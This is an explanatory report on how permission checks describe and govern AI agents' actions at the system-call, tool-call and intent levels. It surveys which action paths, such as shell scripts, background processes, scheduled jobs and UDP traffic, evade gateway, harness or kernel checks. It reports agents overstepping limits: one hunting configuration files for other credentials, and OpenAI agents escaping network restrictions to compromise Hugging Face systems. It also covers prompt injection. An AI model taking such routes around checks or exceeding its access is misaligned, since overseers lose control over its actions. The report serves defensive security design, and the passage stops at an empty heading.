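# System calls, tool calls or intent: how to describe an AI agent's actions when checking permissions

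## One action, three descriptions

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. The model itself produces only text. The software treats some of that text as tool calls and carries them out, which lets the agent edit files, run commands or send messages. These actions happen on someone's computer and under someone's accounts, so agent products commonly check each action against a policy, a set of rules for which actions to allow, deny or send to a person for a decision.

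A permission rule has to describe the actions it covers, whether as requests that a program makes to the operating system, as calls to a named tool with particular arguments, or as things the user did or did not want. All three descriptions can be true of a single event, but they contain different facts about it, and a rule can only use the facts in the description it uses.

### From the request to the effect

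An action starts in the harness, the software around the model that passes its requests to tools and returns the results. In Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model answers with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. If the model makes a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message instead, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

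Some tools are narrow, such as one in Bolin's example list that takes a latitude and longitude and fetches a weather forecast. Codex also has a shell tool, whose main argument is a command to execute. A shell is a program that runs typed commands on a computer. In its manual for Bash, a common shell, GNU describes a shell as both a command interpreter and a programming language. A call to the shell tool can therefore contain an entire program, which can start other programs that the harness never dispatched.

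A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the machine's files, processes and devices. Any program must make one to open a file or a network connection. The Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. Programs usually make system calls through wrapper functions in a library, so a mail tool's developer may never write one by hand. If the tool runs on another company's server, it makes most of its system calls there, and the user's own kernel handles little more than the connection to that server.

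A sandbox works at this lower end of the path. It is a set of limits on files, processes and network access that the operating system imposes on a program and its children, so the kernel refuses a forbidden operation whichever command led to it. How much of the agent it confines depends on the harness. In January 2026, Bolin wrote that Codex's sandbox covered only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from external servers had to enforce their own limits. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, distinguishes what the agent can touch from when it must ask. A sandbox controls only what the agent can touch. Permission rules in the harness can control both, but they apply to tool calls and don't restrict the processes those calls start.

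An enforcement point is where a system stops an action and checks it against the policy. Its location determines what information it has. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares a gateway, which stands between the harness and its tool servers, with monitoring in the kernel. The gateway receives full tool requests, but only those that pass through it. Kernel monitoring records nearly every action of the agent's processes, but its records contain no message content and include activity from unrelated programs.

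### A summary for Alice

Suppose a user types "Send the approved summary to Alice." The agent can read a folder of reports and send mail from the user's account. The folder holds several drafts of a quarterly summary, and the user's manager has approved one of them.

At the level of intent, the user wants Alice, a colleague, to receive the signed-off version, and wants nobody else to receive it and nothing else to be sent with it. The user left most of this out of the six-word request, including which Alice and which file they meant, and that nobody else should get a copy. A human assistant would fill in these details without noticing.

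The model has to fill them in too, and its answers appear in the tool call:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": ["alice@example.com"],
    "subject": "Quarterly summary",
    "body": "Hi Alice, here is the approved summary.",
    "attachment": "/work/reports/summary-v3.pdf"
  }
}
```

The recipient and the file now have exact names, and a rule can refer to either. The approval is reduced to a word in the body of the message. The model concluded that version 3 is the one the manager approved, but nothing in the call shows whether it is.

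If the mail tool runs on the user's machine, the call leads to system calls roughly like these (a real trace would be far longer, with lines for loading libraries and looking up the mail service's address):

```
openat("/work/reports/summary-v3.pdf", read-only)  -> file 5
read(5)                                            -> 48213 bytes
socket(internet, stream)                           -> connection 6
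connect(6, 203.0.113.25, port 443)
write(6, encrypted bytes)
close(6)
```

The system calls still show the file path, but they don't identify Alice as the recipient. The tool encrypts the message before passing it to the kernel, and the address in the `connect` line is the mail service's, which is the same whoever the recipient is. However, this is the only one of the three descriptions that records what the tool did rather than what someone asked it to do. If the mail tool opened a second file, because of a bug or because someone had altered the tool, the system calls would include an extra `openat` line, while the tool call would look the same as before.

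### The reference monitor

The standard for judging a permission check dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's findings on how that might be done safely. The panel was mainly concerned with a malicious user, someone with legitimate access to the machine who could write and run programs on it. An agent with a shell tool is in much the same position, whether or not it is malicious.

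Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Every time a program refers to another program, to data or to a device, the monitor checks the reference against a list of the kinds of access authorized for that user or program. The list is like a matrix with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson used a separate term for the hardware and software that implement the monitor, but later writers tend to call them the reference monitor too. The implementation has to meet three requirements.

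The permission check must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the check can bypass it. In an agent system, the agent must not be able to rewrite the policy file, the harness's settings or the checking program. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language and monitor for tool calls, assumes that both the monitor and the path that dispatches calls are tamper-proof.

The check must always be invoked. Anderson reasoned that if it is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards. An agent system would need to check every route to the mail service, including any script the agent writes itself. Current products don't do this. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI and found that access checks sat in individual tools. A file write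 that the file tool blocked went through when the agent used the shell.

The permission checker must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and is always invoked. For agents, that favours a compact program separate from the model and most of the harness. *Agenra* checks calls with a core written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, although its users still have to trust the underlying compiler and runtime.

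Anderson applied the requirements to the Honeywell HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program called the operating system's supervisor, which mostly ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware did not check every access. The supervisor was too large to qualify as the monitor itself, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

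Later in the same study, Anderson thought that even a machine of his day could run a secure query system with the check built into the query software, as long as users had only the query facilities and could not use them for general programming. He added that everyone who built the system would have to be trustworthy. Similarly, if an agent has only `send_email` and a tool for reading reports, a check on tool calls can in principle govern everything it does. Adding a shell breaks Anderson's condition, because the agent can then do general programming.

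Developers also write rules into the prompt, such as never to email anyone outside the company. Li and colleagues hold that such rules meet none of Anderson's requirements. It is hard to disagree, because the rules reach the model in the same stream as the user's request and the contents of every file the agent reads, and nothing outside the model enforces them. They may well make bad actions rarer, but they can't serve as the permission check.

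### Three principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings that a design violating one deserves a careful second look. Three recur throughout work on agents.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. This is close to Anderson's second requirement, but Saltzer and Schroeder developed its implications further. The checks must cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also wanted designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by storing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An agent system that follows the principle checks each action before it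 takes effect, however the agent produced it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) does this for system calls that occur while a tool runs. It intercepts and evaluates each call before the kernel executes it, so a denied operation never happens. It also stores some of its decisions, and its arbiter, a language model, can extend permission for one resource to everything beneath a parent of that resource. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted this kind of shortcut to be examined.

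Under least privilege, every program and user has only the privileges needed for the job. The agent in the example needs to read only one folder and send one message, but it is hard to know this ahead of time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, compares agents with Android apps. A developer writes an Android app for a fixed set of tasks and can choose its permissions in advance. An agent gets its task in ordinary language, and the task can change during a conversation.

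Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for this because its mistakes are easier to notice. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas an error in a mechanism that lists forbidden things tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. An agent system built this way would refuse a tool or a recipient that no rule mentions.

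However, refusing by default does little without complete mediation, meaning that every operation is checked. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) states this limit formally for its own design: if an operation does not pass through an enforcement point, there is no policy decision and the default-deny rule does not apply. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes how, when developers add checks by wrapping each tool in checking code, a tool that someone forgot to wrap runs unchecked, with no warning. If the kernel blocks every network route from the tool's process except the one to the check, it refuses the forgotten tool's outside connection. This covers only network traffic, so files and shared memory need their own restrictions.

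### Why an action may need stopping

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a mode in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. It gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one case adapted from the company's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials instead of asking. The agent may also make an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. It may be subject to prompt injection, where text in material it reads steers it away from the user's request. Finally, the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic said at the time that it evaluates every model for this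 but did not see it in practice.

People rank these risks differently. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that he worried more about prompt injection than accidental damage. Real cases are also not always easy to classify. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents got around their network restrictions and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were running in internal training and evaluation with some model-level safeguards off. No outside attacker directed them, and they were pursuing their evaluation tasks. That sounds like overeagerness, though the word seems too mild for an incident of this scale.

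The cause of a tool call may not matter for the permission check itself. Suppose the `to` field in the call above holds a second address. The agent may have copied in Alice's manager to be helpful, or confused two people called Alice and included both. It may have followed an instruction hidden in one of the reports, or the model may have had its own reason for sending the summary out. The tool call could be identical in every case, and blocking it would prevent the harm. Both Anthropic and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argue for stopping a prohibited action whatever produced it.

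Somebody still has to write down which actions are prohibited. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users will make errors if they must translate their idea of what needs protecting into a radically different specification language, and anyone writing rules for an agent has to do this translation. The user thinks of Alice and an approved summary, but the rule has to use the vocabulary of some enforcement point, meaning the things a policy can refer to there, such as file paths and network addresses or tool names and arguments. Security researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the terms in which someone means a rule and the terms in which a system can enforce it. We therefore need to know, for each level, what a policy can refer to and what can happen that it cannot refer to.

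## When a rule can tell two actions apart

A permission check applies a fixed rule to a description of an action, so it gives the same answer whenever the description is the same. A rule at a given level therefore cannot allow one action and block another if both have the same description at that level.

Treat a level as a function *f* that takes a concrete action and returns a name. The concrete action is everything that happens, along with any circumstances that matter, such as whether the manager approved the file. The name is the whole description that the check gets to use. For a check on tool calls, that is the tool and its arguments. Let *W* be the set of actions that somebody wants to permit. A rule at this level amounts to a list of names to allow, so it lets through either every action with a given name or none of them. It follows that:

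> A level can enforce *W* exactly if and only if *f(a)* ≠ *f(b)* for every action *a* in *W* and every action *b* outside it.

If there is no such pair, the rule can allow the name of every action in *W* and refuse all other names. If there is one, allowing the shared name lets *b* through, and refusing it blocks *a*. A rule that allows a name only if *W* contains every action with that name blocks too much, while a rule that allows a name if *W* contains any action with it allows too much. Adding clauses to the rule doesn't help, because they all work on the same name. Sending the action to a person helps only if the person knows, or can find out, something that the name leaves out.

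### Six variants of the message to Alice

The table below is an example made up for this report, not a measurement of any product. In the original action, the agent uses `send_email` to send Alice version 3 of the summary, which the manager approved. Each variant changes one thing. The system-call column covers the programs started, the files opened and the addresses contacted while the message is sent. The tool-call column covers the tool's name and all its arguments. The intent column covers who receives what, and whether the manager approved it. "Same" means that the variant and the original have the same description at that level.

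| Variant | Acceptable to the user? | System calls | Tool call | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The message goes to Bob | No | Same | Different recipient | Different recipient |
| 2. The attachment is a salary list | No | Different file | Different attachment | Different document |
| 3. The manager approved version 2, but the agent still sends version 3 | No | Same | Same | Not approved |
| 4. The body contains salary figures that the agent read earlier | No | Same | Different body | Different content |
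| 5. The agent sends the same message with a shell command | Yes | A shell starts | Different tool | Same |
| 6. The mail tool also reads a password file, without sending it | No | Extra file | Same | Same |

A check on system calls can't distinguish the original from variants 1, 3 and 4. The number of encrypted bytes may differ, but no sensible rule could use that difference. If the check lets the mail tool read version 3 and connect to the mail service, Bob can get the summary, but if it doesn't, Alice won't get it either. A check on tool calls fails on variants 3 and 6.

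Describing actions by intent fails on variant 6. It also doesn't distinguish variant 5 from the original, but this is harmless if the user doesn't care how the message travels. If the user's employer requires all mail to go through the mail tool because the tool keeps a copy, variant 5 is forbidden and a description of intent is no longer enough. Whether a level of description is adequate therefore depends on the policy.

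System calls are closer to what the machine actually did, but neither they nor tool calls can replace the other in permission checks. Variant 1 has the same system calls as the original but a different tool call, so the kernel can't enforce every policy that a tool-call check can. Variant 6 has the same tool call as the original but different system calls, so a tool-call check can't enforce every policy that the kernel can. Using both levels separates every variant from the original except variant 3, which differs from it in a fact about the manager. Someone would have to supply that fact, for example as a record of which file the manager signed off.

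The shell hides more than the table suggests, because the table compares each variant only with the original. Suppose the agent writes a script and runs it with `python3 send.py`. The tool call is the same whether the script emails Alice or Bob, and the system calls show the same files and mail service. Neither description includes the recipient, which a call to `send_email` would show.

A rule may also ignore part of the name it receives. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) divides a tool's arguments into those that carry authority, where a new value can change the recipient or the resource, and those that carry content. For `send_email`, the recipient and the attachment carry authority, while the subject and the body carry content. A rule that compares only the recipient and the attachment therefore treats variant 4 like the original. The division is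 easy to get wrong when nobody has declared it with the tool. On 150 arguments from six third-party connectors, the system's automatic inference missed 25.9% of the roles that carry authority, and each missed argument skips the strict check.

The intent column assumes a best case, in which the check has information about who received what and whether the manager approved it. A real check has the user's six words and whatever else the system gives it.

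*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines two descriptions of an agent's actions. It reads the traffic between the agent and its model, records kernel events from the agent's processes, and matches the two by process ancestry, timing and shared details such as filenames. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server during a software build. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second language model, rather than a rule, concluded that the actions didn't fit the stated goal. A log of system calls alone would have recorded the same file read and connection, but not the goal.

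### Guessing the missing fact

A check could try to estimate what its description of an action leaves out. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses this for an assistant that sends email and moves money. A check can use the calls and a trusted clock to compute whether transfers to one recipient exceed a daily cap. A ban on emailing personal information to anyone not on an approved list is harder to check, because only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains personal information.

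Ray shows that a check given fixed, correct answers to a set of yes-or-no questions can enforce only policies that those answers, the data in the calls and its own memory can express. A check that has to rely on a fallible judge faces a trade-off between false blocks and misses. For this case, Ray shows that any tolerated rate of misses has a lowest achievable rate of false blocks, which no rule, ensemble of judges or wrapper using the same information can beat. More information never makes the best trade-off worse and may improve it. The result assumes that blocking an action doesn't change what the agent proposes next. This assumption often fails in practice because a blocked agent may try another way.

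For a confused pair, the share of allowed actions the check blocks and the share of forbidden actions it misses always add up to 100%, however often it refuses. Suppose messages to Alice are allowed and messages to Bob are forbidden, but both have exactly the same name. If the check refuses that name at random 30% of the time, it blocks 30% of the messages to Alice and misses 70% of those to Bob. A cleverer judge can lower the combined error rate only if the name contains some clue about the recipient.

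### A grant that turns into "may send mail"

A rule can also lose detail after someone has written it correctly. Zhou and Zhang's November 2026 survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describes a user who permits an agent to send summary *S* to Alice. The system records both the summary and the recipient in a structured policy, but then issues the agent a mail-service credential that covers sending mail in general. The service validates the credential correctly and would still deliver *S* to Bob, because the credential doesn't include the limit on recipients.

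Zhou and Zhang give a condition that an implementation has to meet if it is to preserve the policy:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

- *P* is the policy that the user approved, which here permits sending *S* to Alice.
- *M(P)* is what the system uses to implement the policy, meaning its credentials and enforcement rules. Here it is the credential for sending mail.
- *E(M(P))* is the set of effects that those controls allow, whether or not the agent ever produces them. It includes delivering *S* to Bob and sending Alice some other file.
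- α translates concrete effects into the policy's own terms. It takes a particular transmission and returns something like "*S*, sent to Bob".
- ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy allows, in those same terms. Strictly, its members are sequences of effects, so the condition can also cover rules over several actions.
- ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right.

"*S*, sent to Bob" is on the left side but not the right, so the mail credential violates the condition even if the agent never writes to Bob. The condition prevents a system from allowing too much but not from blocking too much, so a system that refused all mail would satisfy it. Zhou and Zhang accept that an implementation may block useful work to preserve the restrictions. Exact enforcement would require the two sides to be equal.

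The distinguishability condition explains why the mail service can't fix the problem with the credential. If the service can check only whether the agent "may send mail", it can't distinguish between the agent's messages. It can refuse them all, or something else has to enforce limits on the recipient and the document before the request arrives.

A program can verify Zhou and Zhang's condition only under fairly strong assumptions. The policy and the "effect contracts", which describe what tools do, must be in a restricted formal language. If α can't resolve an argument to one exact resource, it must include every resource the argument might refer to. The system must also prevent effects that bypass the controls, because the calculation would not include them.

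The mail credential in the survey is hypothetical, but real ones are similar. OAuth, the standard that lets an application act on a user's account at another service, expresses permissions as scopes. Google describes the Gmail scope `gmail.send` as "Send email on your behalf." No scope on its Gmail list is limited to a particular recipient or document.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that finer scopes wouldn't solve this. A scope covers an operation such as "transfer" but not its arguments, and there are far too many possible combinations of arguments to list. Some values also don't exist when the user gives permission. If a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a bank balance, the right amount depends on a balance that another server hasn't returned yet. In the paper's tests, calls that kept the operation but changed the amount or the recipient all passed a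 scope check.

In their alternative, each server works out from the user's request which call to expect, including its arguments, and compares the actual call with it. This blocked all 634 unwanted calls in their benchmark. But only 71 of the 100 tasks, as originally worded, went through without a question to the user, because the other 29 left out details or referred to details given elsewhere. After the researchers added those details, all 100 went through. Describing actions in more detail lets a rule distinguish more of them, but someone still has to specify which ones the user wants.

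When no available permission fits the task exactly, the developer has to grant more access than the task needs, and it may be unclear which permission grants the least excess. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, studied this problem using the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Listing a user's Google Analytics account summaries requires one method. The read-only scope that permits it authorises 73 methods across three services, and the editing scope authorises 148 across two. Neither set contains the other, so each scope authorises some methods that the other does not.

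Xu found that 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, had no unique smallest grant, compared with 3.2% of comparable tasks on Google's services. He built the tasks from the tables' groupings, not from logs of agents at work, so the figures describe the permission systems, not how often an agent runs into the problem. A single risk score doesn't settle which permission to grant. For one Graph task, the choice is between a permission that reaches 355 endpoints and one that reaches 11, and Microsoft assigns both the same privilege level.

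### When the action never reaches the check

In the cases so far, the check received a description of every action. Without complete mediation, some actions never reach the check, so changing its rule can't stop them. A rule that refuses everything would distinguish the two failures. At the kernel, it would stop the message to Bob along with the message to Alice. But if the only check is inside `send_email`, the rule would not stop a script that contacts the mail service directly.

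Control theory treats these as separate requirements. In the framework that Ramadge and Wonham introduced in the 1980s, a supervisor watches a machine and disables some of its events to keep it within a specification. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, restate the two conditions for such a supervisor to exist. Observability means that the specification must not require the supervisor to allow an event after one history and disable the same event after another history that looks the same to it. This is the distinguishability condition applied to histories. Controllability means that the specification must not depend on preventing an event that the supervisor cannot disable. Neither condition implies the other, and exact control needs both.

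A system may also see an action without being able to stop it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that an enforcement mechanism can control from those it can only observe. For example, someone reading a kernel log the next morning may be able to tell the original message from variant 6, but by then the tool has already read the password file.

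Designers sometimes leave actions unchecked on purpose. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor outside the agent and observes only what crosses the agent's input and output channels. It treats temporary files inside the agent's environment as part of the agent and doesn't check them. That is reasonable for a rule about who receives mail, as long as every message has to cross a channel, but it would not work for a rule against making temporary copies of the salary list.

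A confused pair violates Zhou and Zhang's condition if the rule allows the shared name, and an unchecked route does so if it leaves a forbidden effect possible. Fixing a confused pair requires a check that uses more facts, while fixing an unchecked route requires adding a check on that route or closing it.

### Do agents lack intermediate layers?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026) attributes the semantic gap between a policy and its enforcement to agents' lack of layers. Conventional computers have several layers, each with access to different information. The kernel can control which directories a browser may write to, but the browser has to control which cookies go to which website because the kernel can't recognize cookies. "Agentic systems lack these layers", the paper says, because they turn a high-level prompt directly into low-level actions such as tool calls.

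According to the paper, this makes policies hard to write. Formal policies usually cover a fixed set of actions, such as a list of system calls, but agents combine tools as they go and visit arbitrary web addresses. People also want rules that use words like "sensitive" and "harmful", but formal policy languages can't express these words because their meaning depends on context.

When an agent operates a web browser by clicking and typing, a rule based on screen position can't tell some actions apart. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, note that a click at the same position can open an email or delete it, depending on what is on the page. In an early experiment, they blocked an agent from navigating directly to one website, and it reached the site through a search engine instead. They therefore check the requests that a browser already sends over HTTP, the web's standard protocol,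 to change data on a website. A request to add a login key to an account looks the same whichever clicks led to it. The checks use a map from requests to meaningful actions, which they expect each website's developers to supply.

Earlence Fernandes co-wrote both papers, and the earlier one is more careful on this point. Meng and colleagues present the gap as a difficulty specific to browser agents, and write that agents with well-defined, high-level tools can enforce policies at the tool boundary. The `send_email` call is such a layer, since it sits between the user's request and the system calls and specifies the recipient. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a boundary that translates each call into a typed operation on a particular resource before deciding whether to allow it. Commercial services have similar checkpoints. Toyoda and colleagues list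 Microsoft's Agent 365, which routes registered tool servers through a gateway that applies policy when the agent invokes a tool.

The claim that agents lack these layers is therefore too strong if taken literally. Intermediate layers exist, but somebody has to build their vocabulary, which covers only what that person thought to include. In *Agenra*, for example, the application's developer defines the tools' effects and the trusted lookup methods. If a directory returns the wrong address for Alice, the monitor can follow its rule correctly and still let the message go to a stranger. Free text remains a problem even with typed tools. The boundary in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* can restrict a call's typed arguments, but it can't recover a meaning hidden in arbitrary prose, where the salary figures in variant 4 would be.

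The paper's stronger argument is that agents' tools range from simple commands to full shells and online services, and a policy has to cover all of them. A browser's cookie rules work because web pages can only send cookies through the browser. But an agent with a shell and network access may have several ways to reach the mail service, and only one of them goes through `send_email`. On the user's machine, all the local routes pass through the kernel, but the kernel's description of the action doesn't include the recipient.

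## Which of an agent's actions reach a check at all

An agent could get around a check inside `send_email` by running a script that contacts the mail service directly, or by leaving a job for the computer's scheduler to run overnight. Designers of permission systems usually acknowledge such gaps. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), which proposes one set of policies for a whole fleet of agents, limits its guarantee to actions that pass through the components it has instrumented. *Metis* (2026) argues that a permission gate should report which routes it covers, because tools with the same effect can go through different checks.

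Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope, a testing framework, to produce that kind of report. They listed the routes an agent's action can take and worked out which ones a check can cover from each position in the system. Then they replayed a fixed set of actions and compared the check's records with the kernel's.

### Fifteen action paths

The list has 15 "action paths". Six of them involve tool servers, which are programs that supply tools to the harness. The harness can send a tool call over HTTP, through pipes to a server it started, or over some other local channel. A tool inside the harness can also call a tool server, which hides the second call behind the first. The same connections also carry traffic other than tool calls. The harness may request a stored document or prompt from a server, and a server may send a request back, for example for user input.

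An action can begin in the harness's own process in three ways. A tool may compute something in memory and access nothing outside the process. Code in the harness may open a file or a network connection itself. The harness may also act on the model's ordinary output without a tool call, as the coding agent Aider does when it parses a response.

Another three paths involve separate programs. A command can start and finish within one tool call, or it can keep running in the background after the call returns. The agent can also hand a job to a scheduler or another long-running service, which runs it later and outside the harness's process tree. Two more paths lead to the network, one directly and the other through a helper program on the same machine that relays the traffic. The last path is delegation to another agent.

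Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list by looking at how real harnesses produce their effects, and two AI models proposed and reviewed candidates. The list is sensible, but it isn't guaranteed to be complete.

### What each placement covers

The comparison covers eight placements, starting with a harness that has no checks. Three others check actions only at a gateway. A plain gateway receives only tool calls sent over HTTP, and the agent can still open other network connections. A stricter version blocks outbound traffic that avoids the gateway, and the strictest also routes local tool servers through it. Three more placements put a check in the harness. One uses the harness's own permission rules, another combines those rules with a plain gateway, and the third runs a policy engine whenever the harness dispatches a tool. The eighth placement puts the check in the kernel.

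An action counts as checked if its path crosses an enforcement point. It counts as prevented if something outside the policy stops it, such as a network filter, and as bypassed if neither happens. "Checked" means only that the policy could allow or deny the action, so if a badly written rule lets the summary go to Bob, guardscope still counts that message as checked.

The table below gives the outcomes that Toyoda and colleagues derived from the designs before they ran anything. "Full gateway" is the strictest of the three gateways. The harness placements share a column because their outcomes are identical. "Depends" means the outcome varies with the deployment's setup.

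| Path | Plain gateway | Full gateway | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool call over pipes | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool call over another local channel | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool call made by another tool | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Other request to a tool server | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
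| Request from a tool server | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Computation in memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| File or network operation by the harness itself | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Model output used without a tool call | Bypassed | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Command that ends with the tool call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
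| Background process | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Job for a scheduler or service | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
| Connection through a local helper | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |

A plain gateway checks one path, the harness's permission rules check five, and a check in the kernel covers 13. The kernel check misses computation in memory, and it catches a scheduled job only if the job later does something the check covers.

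These counts weight every path equally, but agents use some paths more than others. An agent with no shell, whose tools are all on remote servers, might send every action along the one path that a plain gateway checks. A coding agent runs commands frequently, so the same gateway would miss most of what it does. Plain gateways are common. Toyoda and colleagues put 12 gateway products and two Microsoft cloud services in the same position as a plain gateway, mostly from documentation, and could find only one kernel-level control to test.

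Five paths meet no check in any gateway or harness placement:

- file and network operations by the harness itself
- connections through a local helper
- background processes
- jobs handed to a scheduler or service
- requests from a tool server back to the harness

Combining a gateway with harness rules leaves all five unchecked, because none of them passes through either one. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining these placements gives the policy more information to use but doesn't subject any more actions to a check.

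This is right for the five paths, but it is too strong as a general statement about combining controls. The combined placement in the analysis uses a plain gateway, which leaves the rest of the network open. Combining harness rules with the stricter gateway would also stop direct network connections, which harness rules alone let through. A network block would presumably stop a background process from contacting the mail service too, though not from deleting files. It is also odd that a plain gateway may check a tool call made by another tool, depending on how the deployment routes it, yet the same path counts as bypassed once the harness has its own rules. Adding a check in the harness shouldn't reduce what the gateway checks.

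### Coverage against content

A check in the kernel covers the most paths but receives the least information about each action. Suppose a tool reads `/data/r.txt`, an example from Toyoda and colleagues. A gateway receives the request's headers and body, including the tool's name and the file path. The harness's permission rules can use the tool's name, its arguments and the session's context. A policy engine at the point of dispatch receives the path as a typed value, without the tool's name or the session. A kernel check receives the system call that opens `/data/r.txt`, the process that made it and that process's parent.

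All these descriptions include the path, so a ban on reading that file could work at any of the four points that the action reaches. But the kernel check can't enforce a rule that the agent may read the file only with a particular tool, or only in a particular session, because it has no information about which tool or session the system call belongs to.

Somebody also has to match the kernel's records to the agent's actions. Toyoda and colleagues had trouble with this because their kernel sensor could not tell which tool call had caused an event. When an action left no record at a check, they identified it by its target, which they had fixed in advance. This method works in a test but not on a developer's laptop, where nobody knows beforehand which files the agent will open.

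Because of this trade-off, they recommend combining checks at different layers, such as harness rules with monitoring in the kernel. In principle, the harness checks the one path that is invisible to the kernel, and kernel monitoring covers most of what the harness misses.

### The measured runs

Toyoda and colleagues then ran all eight placements with Pi, an agent harness, and repeated the plain-gateway test with a second harness, OpenClaw. They used a test program instead of a language model to replay the same 15 actions each time, so the agent's choices could not affect the result. The 15 actions do not correspond one-to-one to the paths. Seven were tool calls, over HTTP or pipes. The other eight were direct network operations, file writes, process starts and credential accesses.

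Before each run, the test program issued an action that the policy had to deny, and it continued only if the check refused the action and logged the refusal. This prevented a check that was still starting up from being mistaken for one that missed everything. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened during the run. An action counted as denied only if the sensor found no trace of its effect, regardless of what the check reported.

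The results matched the derived outcomes for the kinds of action tested, except that the kernel tool fell short of what its position allows.

| Placement | 7 tool calls | 2 direct network operations | 6 file writes, process starts and credential accesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gateway | Checked if over HTTP | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Gateway with other outbound traffic blocked | Checked if over HTTP | Prevented | Bypassed |
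| Full gateway | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
| Harness, with or without a gateway | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Kernel tool | Bypassed | 1 checked, 1 bypassed | Checked |

With both harness rules and a gateway in place, every tool call went through a check. The other eight actions took effect in every run without a policy check. An operator reading only the decision log would have seen all the tool calls but none of these eight actions.

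To check actions in the kernel, Toyoda and colleagues used ActPlane, a tool from *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) that lets agents write rules for the kernel to enforce. It allowed six actions, denied one and missed eight. The missed actions were all seven tool calls and one message sent over UDP, a network protocol that lets a program send data without first opening a connection.

The UDP message was therefore the only action that neither ActPlane nor the harness rules checked. Nobody ran the two together, but on these figures the pair would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. This supports combining layers better than the derived table does, because it reflects the gaps in a real kernel tool.

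The evidence is still narrow. The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls over pipes, operations by the harness itself, and direct network connections. The other 11 rows of the derived table, including every "depends", rest on analysis alone. Those rows include the ordinary shell command that starts and ends within a tool call, probably the most important path for coding agents. The workload did include process starts, but they bypassed the harness's rules, so they presumably did not come from calls to a shell tool. The harness placement also had no operating-system sandbox, although several coding agents offer one.

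The runs also don't show how well any of these checks would stop an attack. ActPlane's one denial shows that it can deny something, but it doesn't give a success rate. Zheng and colleagues offer some evidence from their own tests, which replayed coding sessions that broke a project's rules. Checks on tool calls did about as well as ActPlane when the agent broke a rule directly, but their success rate fell almost to zero when the forbidden action was hidden behind a harmless-looking command.

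### Why the kernel tool missed so much

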